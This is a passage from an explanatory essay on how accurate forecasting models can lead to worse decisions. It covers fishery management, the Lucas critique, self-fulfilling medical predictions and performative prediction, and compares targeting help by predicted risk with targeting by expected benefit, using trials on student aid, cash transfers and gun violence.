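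According to Boettiger, a manager using model 2 would see little sign of a problem, because stock sizes and catches would match the forecasts. The equations in the draft suggest that this claim is a little too strong. With 5 left in the water, model 2 forecasts a stock of 6.25 the next year, while the true average is about 5.63. A 10% gap is within the normal range for a single year, but the average catch would be only half what model 2 predicts, which a manager who kept records for a decade should notice.

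Noticing the gap would not necessarily lead to a better policy. If the manager lowered the growth rate in model 2 from 0.5 to 0.25, the forecasts at a stock of 5 would be right on average, but the recommended stock would still be 5. The manager would conclude that the fishery was unproductive, when it was overfished. Both explanations fit equally well at a stock of 5, but at a stock of 8 the revised model predicts growth of 0.4, while the true figure is 1.64. To discover this difference, the manager would have to cut the catch for several years, contrary to the model's recommendation. Boettiger suggests such experiments as one possible remedy, but warns that they are not always a good idea.

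### Learning from more data

A manager who keeps learning can still make this mistake. Boettiger tested this with a manager who began 99% confident in model 1 and updated that belief after each year's count. With only the two models to choose from, the manager became almost certain of model 2 after a single update. This follows from the equations. With 8 left in the water, model 1 forecasts a stock of 16 the next year, but the true average is about 9.6.

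The catches, discounted over time, were then worth 58% less than if the manager had used model 1 throughout. When Boettiger repeated the test with 42 candidate models, which had the same type of growth curve but different parameters, the loss fell to 32%. In both tests, a manager who ignored the new data and kept the original beliefs did better than one who learned from the data.

In standard decision theory, free information does not make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. That result depends on the truth being among the possibilities the decision-maker considers, and none of the 42 curves had the true curve's shape. A more flexible set of curves, with data from enough different stock sizes, would have solved the problem in this simulation. Boettiger doubts that this would work for real ecosystems, because they are too complex for any set of candidate models to include the truth.

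### How common the trap might be

Boettiger's simulations show that choosing the better forecaster can lead to worse results, but he acknowledges that they cannot show how often this happens. A simulation lets a researcher compare two policies on the same fishery, which is rarely possible in the real world, but the researcher also chooses the models. Model 1 is an odd candidate, since it predicts almost five times the true growth at a stock of 8. Boettiger replies that its success isn't just luck, because it correctly captures the feature that matters for the decision. That is true, but a manager who didn't know the true equation would have had no reason to trust model 1 about the peak when its forecasts were so far off.

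Boettiger expects the trap to be more common where systems are complex, managers observe only part of them and few actions are available. When a manager has only a handful of choices, many inaccurate models will still recommend the best option. But Boettiger accepts that better forecasts often lead to better decisions, and notes that real managers rarely judge models on forecasting skill alone.

### Choosing a model for economic policy

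In economics, the most accurate forecasting model may have no connection to policy. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, consider a device that forecasts that next period's growth will equal last period's. It recovers quickly from location shifts, but it contains no policy variables, so it predicts no effect from any tax change. They imagine a finance minister who sees the forecast and responds with a major new policy. The device's forecast would stay the same, which nobody would find credible.

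They also argue that a model can forecast badly and still be useful for policy, and illustrate this with UK consumer spending in the 1970s. They treated one model, in which spending depends on income and inflation, as the truth, then fitted a second model that left out inflation. Rising inflation after the first oil crisis changed the usual ratio of spending to income, so the second model forecast poorly from mid-1974 to mid-1976. Its average error over those eight quarters was 2.64%, compared with 0.75% for a simple time-series model.

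Hendry and Mizon next simulated a tax cut that raised incomes by 2.5%. The model without inflation predicted a rise in spending close to the true one, while the time-series model predicted no change. Adding the predicted effect of the tax cut to the time-series forecasts reduced their average error over the first four quarters from 2.27% to 0.10%. The correction did not help over eight quarters.

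The tax cut was a favourable test for the model without inflation. Hendry and Mizon generated the new data from the full model, so people in the simulation responded to income the same way before and after the oil crisis. The exercise shows that a model can forecast badly and still be right about a policy, but in a real economy the response to income might have changed too.

A poor forecasting record is still a reason to doubt a model's policy advice. Hendry and Mizon list three faults that make a model invalid for policy: it has the wrong causes, the link between the policy and its target can break down, or the policy changes the relationships in the model. They accept that these faults can also cause forecasts to fail. In one of their examples, the exchange rate determines national output until the interest rate takes over without the forecaster's knowledge. The old model then forecasts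 badly because its account of the causes is out of date. Its estimate of how a change in interest rates affects output is better than assuming no effect only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect.

Forecast errors alone may not show whether an economist is facing this case or the consumer spending case. Checking whether the model's coefficients stayed stable through earlier shifts, as with narrow money, can help, though Hendry and Mizon expect the answer to require some judgement. Until someone has checked, a run of bad forecasts should lower confidence in the model's policy advice. It does not justify using the time-series model instead, which would predict no effect from any policy.

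## What happens to an accurate model once people act on it?

The asthma error was in the pneumonia model before any doctor used it, but other errors appear only after people act on a model's forecasts. A model's training data reflect one set of policies and habits, which people may change when they act on its forecasts. Their actions may also cause or prevent the outcome it forecast.

### When people adapt to a policy

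By the early 1970s, most large economic models contained a trade-off known as the Phillips curve, in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. Some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that people base their decisions partly on the policies they expect. A new policy therefore changes their behaviour, which in turn changes the coefficients that economists estimated under the old policy. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique.

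Lucas's example concerns firms that see the price of their own product at once but learn about the general price level only later. When its price rises, a firm can't tell whether customers want more of its product or all prices are going up, so it produces a little more in case demand has grown. Output then rises above its trend only when inflation is higher than firms expected:

output above trend = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

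Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has varied around 2% for years, so firms expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend and unemployment is low. An economist with data from these years would find a stable relationship and could use it to forecast well. But if the government keeps inflation at 4%, firms come to expect 4%, and output returns to trend because 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0.

The slope b can change too. In Lucas's model, b is larger when most price changes are specific to one product. If policy makes the general price level more erratic, firms attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less.

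The resulting error can be large. Lucas considered an investment tax credit that is available for about one year at a time, with gaps of about five years. Firms have a reason to invest while it lasts, and Lucas calculated that it would affect the amount of capital they want about 4.5 times as much as an economist would predict by treating the credit as permanent. He expected a somewhat smaller ratio under more realistic assumptions about delays in investment.

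Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters regularly adjusted the models' intercepts, which works well while behaviour changes slowly. But he argued that this success was no evidence of whether the models could evaluate a new policy. He thought economists could predict the effects of a policy only if it followed a rule that the public understood.

### How often adaptation makes forecasts fail

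Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, argues that the Lucas critique probably explains few forecast failures. These failures come mainly from location shifts, and a change in how people respond to a policy need not cause such a shift.

He illustrated this with a simulated economy of two variables over 120 periods. Halfway through, three of the four coefficients linking each period to the last changed sign, while the averages stayed the same. Standard tests detected the change in fewer than a quarter of 1,000 runs, even though they used the date of the break. A model fitted to all 120 periods sometimes gave the wrong sign for the effect of a shock, which would have misled a government relying on it.

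Hendry also questions whether people adapt as Lucas assumed. In an economy with sudden shifts, people may do best with a simple rule, such as expecting last year's inflation to continue, and they can keep using it when policy changes. In the example above, output would then depend on the change in inflation since last year, both before and after the new policy. A model with that equation would still hold after the policy change, and would correctly predict that a move to 4% inflation raises output for only one year.

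Hendry argues from theory and simulations, and he did not count how many real forecasts failed for each reason. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) reviewed the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. But if tests miss most changes of this kind, failing to detect them is weak evidence that people didn't adapt.

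Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identify one reason the usual tests miss shifts in a model's coefficients after a policy change. The tests assume that random errors are equally large before and after the change. Lubik and Surico simulated the US central bank's move to a tougher policy on inflation around 1980, which made the economy less volatile as well as changing the coefficients. Once they allowed for the change in volatility, they found shifts in the coefficients in both the simulations and actual US data.

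Historical studies have found different effects in different episodes. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, found sizeable shifts in wage equations in more than a century of British data and nearly a century of American data. The shifts came when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the late 1960s. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that the US policy change of October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial effect on the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. Bond investors seem to have adapted faster than people setting wages and prices.

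Hendry is probably right that adaptation seldom causes the most dramatic forecast failures, but that gives a government little reassurance about its policy model.

### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

In medicine, a forecast can influence an outcome more directly, by determining who gets treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life. Because the treatment has serious side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients with the best chance of surviving six months. It builds a model that forecasts survival from how fast a tumour grows.

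Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, but radiotherapy works better on those tumours. Suppose the centre has 1,000 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. Among those with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months with or without treatment. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive six months with treatment and 30% without.

| | Treat everyone | Treat only slow tumours |
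|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 350 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 250 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| Share of survivors who had slow tumours | 58% | 70% |
| Share of deaths among patients with fast tumours | 63% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When a model gives only two different forecasts, its AUC is the average of the two shares above it in the table. Under the new policy, 100 more patients die within six months, and the model now appears better at telling survivors from non-survivors. It ranks patients exactly as before, but the centre has made outcomes even worse for the group with the worse forecast.

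Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, if the mix of patients stays the same, this can happen whenever a centre that used to treat everyone, or no one, starts using a two-valued forecast to decide whom to treat. AUC rises if the outcomes of the two groups move apart and falls if they move closer together, so its meaning depends on who received treatment before and who receives it now.

| Who gets treatment now | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
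|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with better forecasts | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with better forecasts | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with worse forecasts | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with worse forecasts | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

In their simulations, harm occurred alongside a rising AUC even under ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, so their results can't show how often this happens in hospitals. But doctors do follow the practice they worry about, using prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook.

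### What calibration reveals

Checking the model's calibration would have exposed the problem at the cancer centre. The model learned from treated patients, so it forecast 50% survival for those with fast-growing tumours. After the centre stopped treating these patients, only 30% survived.

A second theorem by van Amsterdam and colleagues generalises this. For each group of patients,

change in survival = change in the share treated × effect of treatment

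Doctors go from treating all patients with fast tumours to treating none. Treatment raises these patients' survival by 20 points, so their survival falls by 20 points. If a model is calibrated for a group both before and after doctors start using it, survival in that group has not changed. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the treatment makes no difference to its survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for deciding on treatment.

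That conclusion is too strong if a treatment has drawbacks besides its effect on the forecast outcome. Suppose the centre had used the same model to treat only fast tumours. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, and the model would have remained calibrated, but 500 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not improve their survival. The theorem shows only that using the model did not change the outcome it forecasts.

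It also applies to groups whose members respond alike. If a model gives two kinds of patient the same forecast, and the new policy helps one kind as much as it harms the other, the forecast stays calibrated even though the policy affects both.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that an epidemic forecast may look wrong afterwards because a government acted on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a hospital example, in which a patient's high predicted risk of readmission prompts care that prevents the readmission.

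In the nurse-visit example, acting on the model's forecasts lowers its accuracy score. Suppose the hospital has not yet started the visits, and a model correctly forecasts that 60% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones will return. The hospital then sends nurses to every severe patient, and their return rate falls to 45%. Overall returns fall from 40% to 32.5%. The model is no longer calibrated, and its AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.64. A manager who withdrew the model because its accuracy had fallen would end a policy that prevents 75 returns per 1,000 patients.

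Retraining the model on the new data can also lead nurses to stop visits that were helping. Suppose the rule is to visit anyone with a risk of 50% or more. The retrained model forecasts 45% for severe patients, so the nurses stop visiting them and the patients' return rate goes back to 60%. The next version forecasts 60%, the visits resume, and the return rate falls to 45% again.

### Why a stable model may still be a bad one

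*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of models that affect what they forecast. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use model θ. Model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average error on D(θ), so retraining it on that data gives the same model again. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest average error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

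Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening to someone in a group when nobody makes a forecast, and each percentage point by which a forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to that 70%. A forecast of 70% then raises the chance to 74%. If the forecaster retrains the model on the new data, the next forecast will be 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%. Further rounds settle at 75%, because a forecast of 75% produces a chance of exactly 75%.

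The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the event then happens only about 77% of the time. Its Brier score is slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the forecast pushes the outcome closer to certainty, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The Brier score doesn't measure whether the event is good or bad for anyone.

At the cancer centre, a retrained model would forecast 70% survival for slow tumours and 30% for fast ones. If the centre treats only patients with forecasts above 60%, the next year's data will match these forecasts exactly. The model is stable and calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70. It is also performatively optimal, because no other model used with the same cutoff has a lower Brier score. But overall survival is 50%, and treating everyone would bring it back to 60%.

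The centre would not discover this from its own records, because it no longer treats anyone with a fast tumour. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model in much the same way, as one that the data it produces cannot show to be suboptimal. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) adds that these data generally contain no information about how any other model would perform in use.

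Stability is not guaranteed either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. They also show that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. Cutoffs violate the condition about small changes, because a tiny change in a forecast can switch a treatment on or off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there may then be no stable model, as with the nurses and their 50% rule. Outside the favourable conditions, methods that look for a stable model can even end up at the model with the highest error, as an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows.

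### Early warnings in Wisconsin schools

Between 2012 and 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that forecast whether students in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, family income and school size. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of records. About 97% of the students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk.

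To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity* design. The system assigned labels by applying a cutoff to a continuous score, so they could compare students just above and just below the cutoff, who were nearly identical except for the label. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12. The data are compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The estimate applies only to students near the cutoff, not to those at the highest risk.

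A weak effect would not be surprising, since a label can help only if someone acts on it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for responding to the scores and did not systematically record what they did. Some responses may have been harmful. The Markup, a news organisation, found that the labels might be giving teachers a worse impression of students, according to Privacy International's summary, *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*. If so, the average effect could combine benefits to some students with harm to others.

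Randomised trials of other school warning systems have found modest effects. One trial covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, and about half the schools introduced an early warning system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence than the rest, but Perdomo, Britton and colleagues report no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same trial also found fewer failed courses. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether the warnings raise graduation rates, and schools in the larger trial had considerable difficulty implementing the system.

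### Monitoring a model in use

Regulators have mostly planned to monitor medical models by checking whether their forecasts stay accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find this emphasis in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency, and consider it inadequate. Hospitals could compare patients' outcomes before and after introducing a model, but other things may have changed in the meantime. The researchers prefer a trial that gives randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers access to the model and compares their patients with those of caregivers without access. Such a trial measures the effect of using the model, including the effect of any unexpected changes in treatment.

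A developer can also test for an effect before release by assigning forecasts at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many people this takes. If the outcome occurs at rate p₀ after one forecast and p₁ after the other, the number needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

For patients with fast tumours, whose survival is 50% or 30% depending on the forecast, this gives 47 per group. Distinguishing a graduation rate of 75% from one of 70% takes about 613 per group, and distinguishing 71% from 70% takes about 16,000. These are minimums, because a test of that size would detect the effect only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly twice as many people.

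The calculation assumes that a forecast affects everyone in the same way. If a high-risk label helps some students and discourages others, the effects may cancel out and the test may detect no effect. Random forecasts also raise an ethical problem when people act on them, since the cancer centre would have to withhold an effective treatment from randomly chosen patients.

Where randomisation isn't acceptable, researchers can compare people on either side of a cutoff, as in Wisconsin. Ordinary versions of this method, called regression discontinuity, assume that one patient's outcome doesn't affect another patient's treatment. That assumption can fail if the model keeps learning, because one patient's outcome can alter the model that guides the next patient's treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a version for models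 that adapt and tests it in simulations of a heart-disease model.

Some clinical AI systems now have a second model, called a judge, that accepts or rejects the first one's outputs. If clinicians review only the accepted outputs, they will never see what the judge wrongly rejected, so *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that they check samples of the rejected outputs as well. It also recommends retesting the judge on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, to detect changes in its behaviour. The fixed set may no longer resemble the hospital's current patients, so the paper recommends that clinicians review new cases too.

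## Do the people at highest predicted risk gain most from help?

Wisconsin's early warning system labelled the students least likely to graduate on time so that schools could help them first. Many public bodies ration help this way. An agency trains a model to predict who will do badly without help, ranks people by the prediction and works down the list until it runs out of places. Sharma and Wilder (2025) call this risk-based targeting in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, and mention humanitarian aid and services for homeless people as other examples.

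The method is popular partly because the agency can train the model on records from before the programme existed, without running an experiment. People at high risk also seem to have the strongest claim to help and the most to gain from it. A programme could lower a 90% risk of a bad outcome by up to 90 percentage points and a 10% risk by at most 10, but the actual gain depends on how much the programme changes the outcome.

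### The same risks with different benefits

The benefit of help depends on the *baseline risk* (the chance of the bad outcome if nobody helps) and the chance with help. In the invented hospital, a nurse visit lowers the chance of return by 15 percentage points for severe patients and 10 for mild ones. If the nurses can make only 500 visits, they prevent 75 returns by visiting severe patients, 50 by visiting mild ones, and about 62 by choosing patients at random, so risk is a good guide here.

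Suppose instead that a visit lowers a severe patient's risk only from 60% to 55%. Visiting the severe patients then prevents 25 returns, half as many as visiting the mild ones. In both cases, records from before the visits began would show return rates of 60% and 20%, so a model trained on those records would rank the patients in the same order and its forecasts would be equally accurate.

The two quantities can differ even when a treatment is, in one sense, equally strong for everyone. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Many statistical models assume that a treatment adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a reminder adds 0.4 to everyone's log-odds of filing a form, which multiplies the odds by about 1.49. If p is a person's chance of filing without the reminder, the chance with it is

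1 / (1 + e^−(ln(p/(1 − p)) + 0.4))

| Chance of filing without the reminder | With the reminder | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 59.9% | 9.9 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 |

The gain from a reminder is largest for someone with about a 45% chance of filing. A reminder makes filing a little easier or more appealing, which is enough to sway people who were already close to filing. People who were almost certain to file have little room to improve, and most of those who were very unlikely to file need more than a reminder. An agency that starts with the people at highest risk of not filing would first reach a group that gains 2.3 points.

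### Students who were close to filing

Two large trials at the City University of New York fit this pattern. US students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the university and the non-profit ideas42 randomly chose students at its community colleges to receive extra texts and emails about renewing by the end of June. The messages included tips, information on where to get help and a warning that students might pay more for college if they didn't file. Other students received only the usual emails.

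Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed the results for more than 53,000 students. The messages raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 (6.4 percentage points) and from 38% to 50% in 2018 (12.1 points).

The researchers then asked which students a college should choose if it could message only half of them. They used the 2017 trial, which had 25,167 students, half of them in the control group. Because the trial had picked who got messages at random, the researchers could evaluate a rule for choosing students that nobody had used. Among the students the rule would have chosen, they compared those who had received the messages with those who had not. They always tested a rule on students whose data they had not used to build it.

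One rule used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that looks for groups of students with different treatment effects. It splits students by characteristics such as age and grades, repeats this thousands of times on different samples, and averages the results. Another rule used a model like the one in the table above. It predicted each student's chance of filing if they received no messages and assumed that the messages added the same amount to every student's log-odds of filing.

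| How the college chooses half the students | Share of the gain from messaging everyone |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file first | Less than a third |
| At random | Half |
| Largest effect according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effect according to the log-odds model | 75% |

Choosing the students at highest risk of not filing was considerably worse than choosing at random. It would have raised the overall filing rate from 36.5% to about 38.5%, while choosing with the causal forest would have raised it to 41.2%. Among the students chosen, the average gain would have been about 4 percentage points when selecting by risk and 9 when using the forest.

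Starting with the students most likely to file worked well, and even beat the causal forest when the college could message a large share of students. But Athey and colleagues point out that before the trial, starting with either the most or the least likely students might have seemed sensible. A model that predicts who would file without a message can rank students, but it can't show which end of the ranking to start from.

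The causal forest did worse than the simpler log-odds model because treatment effects are hard to estimate. They varied only moderately between students, and a student's filing decision is a noisy yes or no. The log-odds model needed to estimate only one treatment effect, and could use the control group to predict filing without the messages. As with omitting causes from economic forecasts, the restrictive assumption helped because it reduced estimation error. In simulations, the causal forest did better when the researchers made the effects vary about three times as much.

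These results apply to text messages, which are a weak, cheap intervention. The researchers found no sign that the messages discouraged anyone, so a college that can text every student has little reason to text only some. Choosing whom to help matters more when help is scarce, as an adviser's time is, but different students might gain most from that help. An adviser who sits down with a student to complete the form might do the most for students who ignore texts. A college would need another trial to find out.

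### Customers who leave after a company contacts them

A programme can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Mobile phone companies lose 15% to 30% of their subscribers each year, according to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. They therefore try to predict which customers will leave and contact them beforehand.

*The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports a large field experiment in which a company recommended cheaper pricing plans to some of its customers. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers who had the offer left, compared with 6% of the control group. The campaign therefore drove away about 40 of every 1,000 customers contacted, even though a more suitable plan gives customers more value and should make them more likely to stay.

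The researchers proposed two explanations and found support for both. The recommendation may have made customers less reluctant to change plans, and so more willing to consider changing company. It may also have made customers who were already thinking of leaving more aware of their past usage. Even a model that perfectly forecast who would leave without the campaign would not have shown that the campaign would backfire.

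The trial tested one kind of offer, and other retention campaigns may work. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) uses field data from a wireless company and a membership organisation to compare targeting customers by their risk of leaving with targeting them by "lift", the causal effect of the campaign on whether a customer stays. A company can estimate lift from an experiment that contacts some customers and not others. In simulations with both datasets, targeting by lift reduced departures more, according to Rajdeep Grewal's notice of the article's award.

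Keeping a customer may still cost more than the customer is worth. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* describes a method that ranks customers by a retention campaign's effect on departures and later income, minus the cost of the offer. In two field experiments, campaigns using this method were significantly more profitable than those using competing models.

### The poorest households and those that gain most

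Companies care about customers' risk only because it affects profit, whereas anti-poverty programmes usually exist partly to help the poorest. Even so, the people in greatest need may not gain the most, because whatever keeps them poor may also limit what they can do with help. For instance, training in running a small business does not help someone who is unable to run one.

In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) examined this conflict in a cash-transfer programme in rural western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly offered every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages about $1,000 in three instalments. The total was about three-quarters of a household's average annual spending. The researchers analysed 4,749 eligible households, including some in villages that received no transfers, and measured their outcomes at varying times over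 roughly the next two years.

They used 16 facts about each household, such as its size and what it owned, to predict how poor it would be without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption, assets and income. They then compared the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most. Without a transfer, consumption per person was 45% lower in the poorest half. But the transfer raised household consumption 64% more in the half predicted to gain most. The differences in gains were smaller for assets and income, and the estimate for assets was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

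Household size was by far the best predictor of both poverty and gain. Larger households consumed more per person without the transfer, and their total consumption rose more with it. They also had more working-age adults, while the poorest households were more likely to have a young or elderly head. Larger households may have gained more because a household with several workers can spare one to try something new with the money.

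Household size complicates the comparison. Every household received the same sum, but the households in the half that gained most had about twice as many members on average, so the gain per person was probably no larger. The researchers' calculations give that gain more weight because more people shared in it for the same cost. There was some evidence that the poorest gained more on an index of food security that behaves more like a per-person measure.

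Which households a programme should choose then depends on how much more an extra dollar matters to a poor household than to a richer one. Haushofer and colleagues (2025), in the published version of the study, conclude that targeting by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". In their central scenario, the planner's aversion to inequality is like the risk aversion of someone who would accept $49 in place of an even chance of $0 or $100. The best half of households to choose then includes 54% of the poorest and 68% of those that gain most. If that person would accept as little as $33, the best half includes 96% of the poorest and 29% of those that gain most.

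All the households in this analysis were poor enough to have thatched roofs, so the study doesn't support moving money from poor households to well-off ones. It also can't show whether giving to some households helps their neighbours more than giving to others, although the transfers had large effects on people who didn't receive them.

Simpler statistical methods can hide the conflict by leading an agency to believe that the poorest benefit most even if they don't. If untreated households of some type happen to have a bad year, comparing them with treated ones will make that type look both poorer and more responsive to help than it really is. In Haushofer and colleagues' study, ordinary regression picked out poorer households than their preferred method did and greatly overestimated how much those households would gain.

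### High risk and response to a programme in Chicago

The READI programme in Chicago tried to prevent shootings by looking for men at high risk and offering them 18 months of paid work together with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts that lead to harmful behaviour. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 2,456 men in five high-violence neighbourhoods to an offer of a place or to a control group.

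The programme found the men in three ways. An algorithm used police records to predict who would be arrested for a violent gun crime or be the victim of one within 18 months. Outreach workers referred men they knew, and a smaller group came from prisons and jails. The researchers used several routes to learn whether the men at highest risk were also the ones who would respond to the programme.

The search for men at high risk succeeded. Over 20 months, there were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men in the control group, 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. If anything, the algorithm's forecasts were too low. It predicted that 11.4% of the men in the study would be involved in gun violence, and about 16% of the control group were.

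The evidence that the programme reduced violence is less clear. The main outcome, an index of three measures of serious violence, did not change significantly. Men who took part had 65% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides than similar men in the control group, but given the number of outcomes tested, a difference this large could be due to chance. The effects were clearest among the men whom outreach workers had referred.

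| | Algorithm referrals | Outreach referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 14% | 9% |
| Started the programme | 37% | 78% |
| Shooting and homicide arrests | No clear change | 79% lower |
| Shooting and homicide victimisations | No clear change | 43% lower |

Part of the difference comes from how many men joined. Outreach workers could not find many of the men on the algorithm's list, and the programme can help only those who take part. At these participation rates, it would need to help each participant from that list about twice as much to achieve the same result per offer. Low participation also makes the estimates for this group imprecise, so there may be an effect that the trial was too small to detect.

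Among the men referred by outreach workers, almost all of the reduction in violence came from those with above-median risk scores, and the estimated effect on the others was close to zero. But men on the algorithm's list with similarly high scores showed no comparable reduction.

It isn't clear why. Outreach workers told the researchers they screened out men who weren't "ready" for the programme. This might have selected men who would respond to it. Yet about three-quarters of the men they referred had below-median scores or no score, and these men showed little benefit. Bhatt and colleagues found that differences in joining rates and hours worked could not fully explain the pattern. The outreach workers may have built better relationships with men they already knew, or found other help for lower-risk men in the control group.

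If men with low scores gain little, the programme should use the algorithm to screen the outreach workers' referrals. If the gains depend on relationships, it should work harder to build them with the men on the algorithm's list. Bhatt and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory because the groups are small. UChicago Crime Lab (2025) has since used interviews and site visits to study how the programme works.

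### How much data it takes to estimate who benefits

Even a trial with thousands of people may be too small to show who gains most. Suppose a trial estimates its average effect with a standard error of s. If researchers split the sample into high-risk and low-risk halves, the standard error is about 1.4s for the effect in each half and about 2s for the difference between them. If that difference is half as large as the average effect, measuring it as reliably as the average effect takes 16 times as many people.

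In the 2017 student-aid trial, the average effect had a standard error of 0.6 points, so the difference in effect between two halves of the sample would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is small enough to detect a 5-point gap. In a trial with 2,500 students, that standard error would be nearly 4 points, and the researchers could easily miss the same gap. Estimating effects for narrower groups requires even more data.

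Sharma and Wilder examined how risk targeting performs with trials of more ordinary size. They reanalysed five:

- Large one-off grants to very poor families in India, which aimed to raise spending
- A US job-training programme, which aimed to raise income
- A liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery
- Acupuncture for chronic headaches
- Smaller kindergarten classes in Tennessee, which aimed to raise test scores

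In most of these trials, people with a worse predicted outcome tended to gain more. The exception was job training, where the gain was about the same at every level of risk. So risk targeting tended to do better than choosing at random, but the confidence intervals overlapped in all five trials. This support for risk targeting is modest, but it suggests that the student-aid result, where the rule did much worse than choosing at random, may be unusual.

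Targeting people by estimated effect didn't do much better than targeting them by risk, and clearly beat it only in the Tennessee trial. In the other four trials, the researchers either had too little data or lacked the information that would have predicted how people responded. An agency that replaced a decent model of risk with a poor model of benefit could easily end up no better off.

Sharma and Wilder then estimated what better models might achieve by letting the ranking use information from each person's actual outcome. With that information, targeting by effect clearly beat targeting by risk in every trial. No agency could rank people this way, and even an excellent model might not come close, because outcomes depend partly on luck that nobody can predict. Better data may offer large gains, but the exercise doesn't show how much of them an agency could obtain.

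They also tested whether an agency without a randomised trial could use ordinary records. To imitate the bias in such records, they removed up to 40% of each trial's data in a way that distorted the estimated effects. When the ranking could still use information from actual outcomes, targeting by these biased estimates generally did at least as well as risk targeting for a policymaker who counts everyone's gains equally. This doesn't show that any set of records would work, because the altered data still included both treated and untreated people, whereas the pneumonia records had no information about how asthmatic patients would fare without hospital care.

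### Helping the worst off for its own sake

Most of these comparisons count a gain as equally valuable whoever receives it, but a policymaker may reasonably value gains to some people more. In the student-aid trial, the messages raised filing by about 4 percentage points among the half of students least likely to file, and by nearly 9 among the other half. A college that considered on-time filing more than about twice as valuable for the students least likely to file would be right to message them first.

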